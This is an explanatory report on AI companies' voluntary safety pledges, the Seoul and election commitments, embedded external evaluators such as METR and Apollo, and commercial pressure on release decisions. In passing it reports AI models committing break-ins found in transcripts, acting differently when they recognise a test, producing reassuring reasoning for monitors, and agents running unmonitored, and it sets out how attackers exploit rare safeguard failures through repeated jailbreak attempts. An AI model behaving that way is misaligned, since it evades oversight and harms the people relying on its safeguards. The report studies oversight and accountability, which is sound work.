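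A looser check by *MIT Technology Review* in July 2024 found a similar pattern. The magazine asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws. Because the companies answered directly, the weak areas in the 2025 study are less likely to be only the result of companies not publishing what they had done.

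Companies can also meet the wording of a promise but miss its purpose. In 2024 the bug bounties of Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, according to the newsletter Transformer, although jailbreaks are among the flaws outsiders are best placed to find. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment" because the language was so vague. Failures were easier to identify where the wording was specific. The commitments mentioned testing whether a model can copy itself, which Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do. Meta replied that it tested for related hacking abilities instead.

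### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI and social media companies signed an accord in Munich on deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight commitments, which included detecting such content, labelling it and educating voters about it. A year later the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what they had reported. The Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, looked at three occasions on which the companies could account for themselves:

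| Who asked | When | How many companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee | May 2024 | 85% |
| The accord's own website | September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| The Brennan Center | December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

Companies seem to have found it harder to ignore a senator than a non-profit organisation. The timing may also have mattered, because the year's big elections were over by December. Only six companies responded on all three occasions: ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Across the three occasions, companies addressed about two-thirds of the commitments on average.

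In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met. It accepted what the companies wrote as true, so even a rating of "met" rests on the company's word. A rating of "not met" does not necessarily mean that a company failed to act, because 65.5% of those ratings went to companies that sent no report. Those companies may have done nothing or may have acted without reporting it.

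Google's ratings depended heavily on how much detail it gave. On the accord's website, Google said in one general sentence that it supported media literacy, and the Brennan Center rated its commitment to public education as partly met. In its letter to Senator Warner, Google described election information panels and €25 million for media literacy, and the rating rose to "met". Other companies stayed vague. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but did not explain how they would find it.

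The Brennan Center also asked companies about the White House commitments and invited them to answer point by point. The replies varied in the same way. Amazon (2025) sent a general statement that included praise for the "best-in-class security" of its new models. Google addressed the commitments one at a time, but under the one on insider threats it described its general security framework and an industry coalition, and mentioned no programme for detecting insiders.

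The accord is partly at fault because it had no agreed way to measure progress, a flaw that Just Security, a law and policy publication, also criticized. It gave outsiders no right to audit the companies' claims. Signing brought the companies good publicity in February 2024, and those that never reported back faced no obvious consequences.

### The Seoul commitments and the record since 2024

Anyone can check one of the Seoul commitments, the promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) records which of nine leading developers had published one by June 2026. Seven of the nine signed at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, produces the Index.

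| Company | Seoul commitments | Overall grade in the Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, framework published and largely in operation | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Signed, framework published, implementation in progress | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, framework published, implementation in progress | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Signed, framework published and largely in operation | D+ (1.32) |
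| Z.ai | Signed, no framework published | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Signed, framework published, implementation in progress | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework published | F (0.33) |

Five of the seven signatories covered by the Index had published a framework. More than a year after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai (which signed as Zhipu AI) had not. The Index leaves out other signatories, such as Samsung and IBM, so this isn't a compliance rate for the whole pledge. The progress reports are also weak evidence. Anthropic's "largely in operation", for example, is the company's own answer to a survey.

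The companies had to publish a framework and set their own limits on risk. The Index's reviewers found that few of the published thresholds are numerical, so outsiders cannot tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found nothing in xAI's framework that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. xAI has formally kept its promise to publish, but its framework may not restrain it much.

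Companies have a worse record on the promise to stop at those limits. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. Strictly speaking, the companies rewrote their promises rather than broke them, but anyone who had relied on the original wording is no better off than if the promises had been broken.

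The grades in the table cover much more than the Seoul commitments. The Institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and protection for whistleblowers. They used public sources up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about against fixed standards, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade averages the six areas on the American scale, where a B- is worth 2.7 and a C+ is worth 2.3. Anthropic narrowly missed a B-, and OpenAI fell below the C+ it received in the previous edition. The companies did worst at preparing for extreme risks from future AI, where none got more than a D+.

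The Index is better read as expert opinion on how good each company's safety practices are than as a record of broken promises. DeepSeek received a failing grade although it had signed nothing at Seoul, and one indicator gives credit for endorsing a ban on developing superintelligence, which none of these companies had promised to do. The Index shares a weakness with the other two reviews, because the Institute could not verify what companies told it and assumed that official reports were truthful. The Institute also keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

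The Index gives a partial update on the 2023 commitments. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026, the Forum announced that members had shared such information, but did not say which companies had done so or what kind of incident was involved. OpenAI has kept publishing reports on malicious uses of its models. But it said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law requires developers to report the most serious ones. The Institute does not assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, the weakest area of 2024, because they so rarely disclose it.

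### Which promises companies keep

Critics of self-regulation often suspect that companies keep only the promises that also serve their business. The scores from Wang and colleagues allow a rough test of this. The last column below is a judgement about each promise, not a measurement by the researchers.

| Promise made in 2023 | Companies credited by the end of 2024 | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
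| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | High, since it advertises the product |
| Report unsuitable uses | 15 of 16 | Some, since it helps if a customer misuses the model |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Mixed, since rivals benefit too |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | Low, and it may invite regulation |
| Test for every risk on the White House's list | 2 of 16 | Some, but thorough tests cost time |
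| Run a programme against insider threats | 1 of 16 | High, since theft would be very expensive |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Some goodwill |

The suspicion fits the highest scores in the table well. Every company described what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues say the market clearly rewards. The suspicion also fits the low score for sharing information with government.

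Commercial incentives explain some of the other scores less well. Companies have strong commercial reasons to protect their model weights, yet they scored lowest on this commitment. That is not decisive, because they may be protecting the weights in secret. Bug bounties are a better counterexample, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. A company that wants cheap help in finding flaws should advertise its programme widely, but the average score for this commitment was 34.4% and eight companies scored zero. Companies that make images and audio scored well on watermarking, even though few customers would pay extra for it.

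Wang and colleagues gave no company the point for explaining AI to citizens, but this may partly reflect how they defined the task. The Brennan Center gave Google full credit for educating the public about AI and elections. The two commitments differ, but not enough to make opposite results likely.

Cost and visibility probably explain the pattern better than profit alone. Watermarking is visible, and most of the companies concerned follow a common industry standard, which makes it easier to adopt. The record on the Seoul commitments looks similar. Publishing a framework costs little and is easy for outsiders to check, and five of the seven signatories in the Index published one. Stopping work on a valuable model would be very expensive, and the decision depends on a private judgement about risk. Four of those five companies have since loosened their pledges to pause.

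The Index's reviewers noted that companies published fuller frameworks as US and EU compliance deadlines approached. Some apparent promise-keeping in 2026 may therefore be preparation for legal duties.

The Joint Commitment will be another test. Most of the companies will probably hire an outside evaluator by the 31 December deadline, because doing so is cheap for companies of their size and easy for outsiders to confirm. Delaying a profitable model because of the evaluator's findings would cost far more, and the public might never learn that the evaluator had advised a delay.

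## Why outsiders cannot easily check a company's safeguards

Anyone can open an account with an AI company and try to make its model misbehave. Researchers and hobbyists do this constantly, and they find flaws. But they are testing a finished product, so they cannot see how the company built it, what went wrong during development, or whether staff are already using a more powerful model.

### What stays inside the company

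Developers use new models for their own coding and research before releasing them to customers, and some models are never released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, a model some customers could already use. The public had no way to test Model 2.

Apollo Research, a laboratory that studies whether models deceive their developers, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Safety depends heavily on the company's procedures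 too, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model, and nobody can learn that by testing the model.

Customers cannot see a company's training methods either, and these can shape a model in ways that later tests miss. For instance, many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write reassuring text without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's August report disclosed that its training had put this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning. The report also described other mishaps, each of which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one instance agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions.

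No customer could have discovered any of this by using Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, but readers can't tell whether it is complete, or whether companies that publish no such list have had fewer mishaps.

Outsiders also can't see how a company has set its filters. A filter is usually a separate program that scores each request or answer for danger and blocks anything above a cut-off. A lower cut-off stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent customers, so the company has a commercial reason to raise it. Outsiders can see whether a request got through, but not how close its score came to the cut-off, whether large business customers have the same cut-off, or whether the company changed it last week.

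A system card normally gives results for the version that the company released, but earlier versions may have failed the same tests. It matters how many failed and what changes staff made between versions. If staff retrain the model after each failure and then repeat the same questions, the final pass may mean only that the model has learned to handle those questions.

Even the company itself can fail to notice near misses and actual accidents. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model did during a test, and found three of the four break-ins by Claude that it has reported. Staff found the fourth, from January, in transcripts the scan had missed, which they came across in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*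 (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

For about seven months, nobody at Anthropic knew of the January break-in, and the public could not have known either. The episode also supports using outside assessors, because staff noticed that transcripts were missing only when they had to prepare them for an outside assessor.

Companies have also become less open, at least by the best-known measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed the least about their training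 data, the computing power used for training, and what happened after release.

The fall partly reflects changes in the Index. The 2025 edition added new questions and assessed several companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Index also measures openness, not safety, so IBM's 95 does not mean its models are the safest. But the result does not support the idea that companies will become more open on their own as their models become more powerful.

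### Three reasons for secrecy

Companies keep details of their safeguards private because they want to protect trade secrets, they don't want to help attackers, and there is no agreed way to measure safety. Giving an outsider access under a confidentiality agreement largely solves the first two problems but does much less for the third.

Trade secrets are the simplest obstacle to outside checks. A rival could save a lot of money by learning how a company trained its best model, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names computing and training information as commercially sensitive. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares AI oversight with COMPAS, a program that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the method secret, so defendants cannot inspect it. But the program is a fairly simple statistical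 model, and any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if the owner granted access. Similarly, an assessor who signs a confidentiality agreement can assess an AI company's records without passing them to competitors.

A company can also call something a trade secret when it is merely embarrassing, so it matters who decides what counts as one.

Critics sometimes underestimate the security argument for secrecy. If a company published the exact rules of its filter against biological weapons, an attacker could build a copy and practise against it in private. The company would never see the failed attempts that might otherwise have exposed the attacker. But this is a much stronger reason to withhold a safeguard's details than to withhold how often it failed in testing, because a failure rate doesn't reveal which requests got through. A trustworthy assessor could see the details and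 publish the rate, though each extra person with access to the details could leak them.

Confidential access does not fix the lack of settled methods, because the company's own staff lack them too. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. She writes that companies' claims on the subject are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests.

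Others working on the problem agree that the methods are immature. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in October that rapid progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help in developing better practices, which might later inform formal standards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what information assessors embedded in a company should see or how they should report their findings.

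Rost adds that advanced models create kinds of secrecy that COMPAS did not. Because some models behave differently when they recognise a test, an assessor who holds every file may still not know how they act the rest of the time. He calls this adversarial opacity, and he calls the opacity self-referential when the AI system takes part in its own oversight. Anthropic's search for break-ins is arguably a mild example of the second kind. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, and the company had Claude review them. This was reasonable, since people could not have read that many, but if Claude fails to recognise some behaviour as wrong when acting, it might also overlook that behaviour in a transcript. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

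Rost acknowledges that his argument is limited because he rated the six arrangements by himself. The most capable models in his sample also had some of the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he cannot tell whether oversight is poor because the models are hard to understand or because companies designed weak rules.

Access gives assessors far more evidence, which could help to build better methods. But Cotra wants assessors to publish as much of that evidence as possible, for three reasons. Companies often learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could also contribute. Publication also lets people judge the assessors, who might otherwise be careless or too friendly to the companies. Agreeing to confidentiality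 helps assessors get access, but it can keep the evidence from the people best able to check their interpretation.

### How much a clean test can prove

A safeguard that passes every test can still fail a surprising number of times in use. If a company sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and the safeguard blocks them all, it might still fail on others, but rarely enough that the 3,000 tests happened to miss it.

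Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the chance that any one request gets through. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians often look for the value of p at which such a record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

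For small p, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 1,000 out of a million such requests would get through.

The rule gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, and the true rate may be much lower, or even zero. Lowering that limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests without a failure. To show a failure rate below one in a million, a company would need about 3 million tests with no failures. If one of the original 3,000 tests had failed, the upper limit would be about 0.16% instead of 0.1%.

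The calculation also assumes that the check catches every failure. If it catches only half, the ceiling doubles to 6/n. Checks can be incomplete in practice. Anthropic's first scan for break-ins, for example, overlooked a whole set of transcripts.

A determined attacker can push the failure rate above even this ceiling. The rule of three works only if the test requests are a fair sample of the requests the model will later receive, but attackers deliberately look for requests that get past the safeguard. If a safeguard fails only when someone disguises a request in one peculiar way, and one in a thousand of the company's test requests uses that disguise, the average failure rate in testing is 0.1%. An attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time and succeed every time. If the attacker posts it online, other people can do the same.

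Attackers can also keep trying, and a program can make the attempts automatically. At a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance that at least one works. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of jailbreak requests, so ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past its refusals at least once. Filters might still stop the request, and the company might ban an account that keeps trying, which makes persistence harder. Outsiders would also need to know how well those defences work.

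An outsider who reads "no failures in 3,000 tests" needs to know who wrote the requests, whether they differed meaningfully from one another, and whether staff had already used them to fix the model. An assessor inside the company can find this out. The assessor can also attack the safeguard with full knowledge of how the filter works, which is a harder test than most criminals could set. Passing that test is much stronger evidence that the safeguard works than a perfect score on requests the company chose.

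### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic illustrate what an outsider gains by seeing more than the public does. In October 2026 METR published a review of the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. It argued that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch or contain much of what remained.

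*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material the company had withheld from the public. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion after hearing its comments.

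The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

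These reasons matter more than the verdict, since a model that is safe only because it lacks ability stops being safe when it improves. The review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the date Anthropic's assessment covered. AI advances quickly, so the main reason for reassurance had probably already weakened by then.

After reading the withheld examples, the reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though they still agreed that the overall risk was low. A member of the public who read only the published version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have known this without METR. Readers still don't know what the examples were or exactly how badly they reflected on the monitoring.

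The reviewers relied on a document that Anthropic wrote, so they could notice a weak argument or an alarming example but were unlikely to notice anything Anthropic had left out or did not know.

METR (2026) had found similar problems in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that its models could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and counted one missing answer as a no when it summarised the results. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low if it had seen only the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

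When METR reviewed the August report's section on the same risk, it had much deeper access, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

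Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared how the public and private versions worded their estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public version reported a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two but said the company had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

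Anthropic's public statement may well have been literally true, and the company thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Still, a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was well below a level it might already have reached. It took someone with access to the private figures to point this out.

In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but objected to the evidence or its presentation, which suggests that METR was not simply approving whatever Anthropic submitted. But all three reviews concern a single company that chose to invite criticism, and a company with worse practices would have more reason to keep METR out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a wider pilot that METR had run in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The other leading developers, including xAI, did not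 take part.

### The terms of access in late 2026

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR much deeper access. Six METR staff now work with company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. The company compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic also lost the veto it had held over the October review.

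OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors. METR and Apollo Research were already well known for testing advanced models. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common rules for all four, but the scope of each assessment differs.

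| Company and assessor | Scope | What the company can redact or delay | Who pays for what | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Can require redactions in narrow categories, but has no veto | Anthropic provides equipment, offices and tools | Ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw access |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI provides tools and computing power | Four months, unless OpenAI agrees to more |
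| OpenAI and METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information and request delays | OpenAI and METR agree the resources | One assessment at first, with a second agreed in outline |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI pays for computing but pays Transluce no fee | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended in 2027 |
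| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the model's internal workings | The same general rules as for OpenAI's other assessors | OpenAI gets help with its own research, much like a client | A continuing collaboration, which OpenAI need not renew |

Anthropic's terms are the broadest. The company can remove material such as customer data, confidential legal advice and details of how it builds its models from METR's reports (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the contents. This right is useful because if METR writes that an unjustified redaction affected its conclusions, readers at least know to ask about it.

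Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these rights "meta-transparency", meaning openness about the limits of the assessment, and describes them as essential to the agreement. Apollo has six people on the project and will publish two reports. However, it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects readers from rumours, but it can also keep a worried employee's warning from the public.

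The restriction on what Transluce can tell the public about internal-only models is probably the most important one in the table. Transluce's staff will have access to at least one such model. If they found that it was deceiving its overseers, they could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive their full findings, but not the public. This matters because a dangerous model may first do damage during internal use. The restriction does not apply in the same way to all of OpenAI's assessors, since Apollo will examine internal use and report on it.

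Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disagreements to the board's committee.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's 12 September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the November agreements as fulfilling the Joint Commitment and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements could fulfil the Joint Commitment and still fall short of the pledge, because the Joint Commitment let the company decide how much access to give.

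Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The public should not count Goodfire's help with safety research as an audit, though it may well be more useful to OpenAI than another audit would be.

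Anthropic's criteria say that outside assessors should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up outside assessment, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding it. Several other industries have had trouble with auditors paid by the companies they audit. Anthropic's other assessors, including Accenture and SecureBio, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

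### From reporting to accountability

In April 2026, before these agreements existed, Rost found that self-reporting was the only accountability mechanism behind the leading AI companies' voluntary commitments. Under the definition he used, a company is accountable only if outsiders can see what it does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification is not good enough. Self-reporting met only a weak form of the first condition.

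The first part of his finding is now out of date. METR staff can see Anthropic's internal records and tools, and OpenAI has opened selected models, training data and monitoring systems to its assessors. Even in April the finding was slightly too harsh, since METR had already begun reviewing Anthropic's reports and had just finished its pilot with four companies. Rost was also unsure whether the models or the institutions were to blame. The models are no easier to understand than they were in April, but the new terms let outsiders see more, so at least some of the earlier secrecy came from how the companies chose to operate.

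There has been some progress on making companies justify themselves. When METR publishes an objection, Anthropic has to answer it or visibly ignore it, and Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's board committee. But no company has to answer an assessor's questions at a public hearing, and each company still chooses its assessors.

The assessors still cannot delay a release, fine a company or order it to fix a safeguard. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, chiefly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. The comparison with bank examiners fails here because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and they work for an agency that can punish it.

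Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. METR's published reviews are somewhat reassuring, because its staff have criticised Anthropic in public several times. But friendships may affect what people think of investigating, and that would not show up in a published review. While the field is so small, though, stricter rules could exclude many of the people who understand these models well enough to assess them, because they have worked with, or at least know, the people who build them.

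Gyges also complains about staffing, and this complaint is hard to dismiss. Anthropic's search for break-ins covered 481 million transcripts, or about 80 million for each of the six METR staff. They will have to rely on samples and software, often Anthropic's own, and on employees who tell them where to look. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that assessors also need expertise and tests that other people can repeat. An industry body could certify assessors who meet these requirements, but it could not give them power over a release.

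For now, an assessor's power comes from what it can publish. That may be enough when the finding is simple and embarrassing, because customers, journalists and investors will understand it. Publishing is likely to have less effect when the finding is that a company's evidence is inadequate but the risk is probably low, which is what METR has mostly found so far. Anthropic can agree with much of such a review and still release its next model on schedule.

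## How commercial interests weaken a company's own rules

METR can criticise Anthropic's safety evidence, but it cannot delay a release. Most of the people who can delay one work for the company or sit on its board, and many own shares in it. Anthropic's rivals are also preparing their own models.

### Who gains from an early launch

Suppose a new model is ready to sell and the safety staff ask for another six weeks of testing. Launching without the delay would bring in revenue sooner and might win customers before a rival's model appears. Both would tend to raise the value of the shares that executives and employees hold.

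Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, owns only about 2% of the company, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*. Before the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. At that price Amodei's stake would be worth $30 billion, and a 1% change in the share price would change its value by $300 million. He wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge weakens the personal financial motive, though people who plan to give their money away may still want more to give.

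Suppliers can gain from an AI developer in several ways at once. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers financing to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and still offers Anthropic up to $10 billion in further financing, although Google DeepMind is one of Anthropic's main rivals. Neither investor would welcome a long delay to a successful model.

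A developer also has to pay for computing power whether or not its next model is ready. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic needs to grow very fast to afford them.

The company does not need to rush any launch to survive, however. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and expected to net about $117 billion more from the share sales. With that much money, it can afford six weeks of testing. The commercial pressure comes more from fear of falling behind than from a shortage of cash.

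### Who can refuse a release

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation could overrule that decision, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Foundation controls OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and can appoint or remove every one of those directors. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also gave the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

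This formal power is strong, but the Foundation has a conflict of interest in using it. Many of its directors also sit on the board of the business, and it owns 26% of the business. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, which would make that stake worth about $190 billion. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to reduce the conflict. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings without a vote.

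The strongest power OpenAI's directors hold is dismissing the chief executive, and they have used it once, under an earlier corporate structure. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

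OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 but reinstated him within days. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the employees and investors could take most of the company's value elsewhere. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. The case is still the best evidence of what can happen when a board overrules management, and a safety committee that blocked a very profitable model might face the same threat.

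Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the company added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to commit itself to safety while still making profits for investors. The Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and it can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors.

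Anthropic describes the Trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI, but the check is indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus Anthropic issued before its listing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors who might block a dangerous release. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for Anthropic's management to defer to the board on such a decision.

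The Trust can also lose its majority on the board when a seat is vacant. In October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that the chief executive could break a tie under the rules at that time. The agreement that governs the Trust is not public.

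Filling the seat would only partly solve the problem. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng, the board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for one designated seat and put the matter to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. If the employees sided with the committee, the Trust would be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz presumably means this when he writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

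Anthropic's employees own shares, so they are not the disinterested judges that the trustees are supposed to be. They would not necessarily vote for faster releases, though. Many joined because they worry about AI, and employees of leading AI companies signed the July 2026 call for help in pacing development.

| Safeguard against commercial pressure | Power | Main weakness | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
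| OpenAI Foundation | Appoints and removes all directors of the business | Shares many directors with the business and owns 26% of it | An earlier non-profit board dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Depends on what the company tells it | No publicly known halt |
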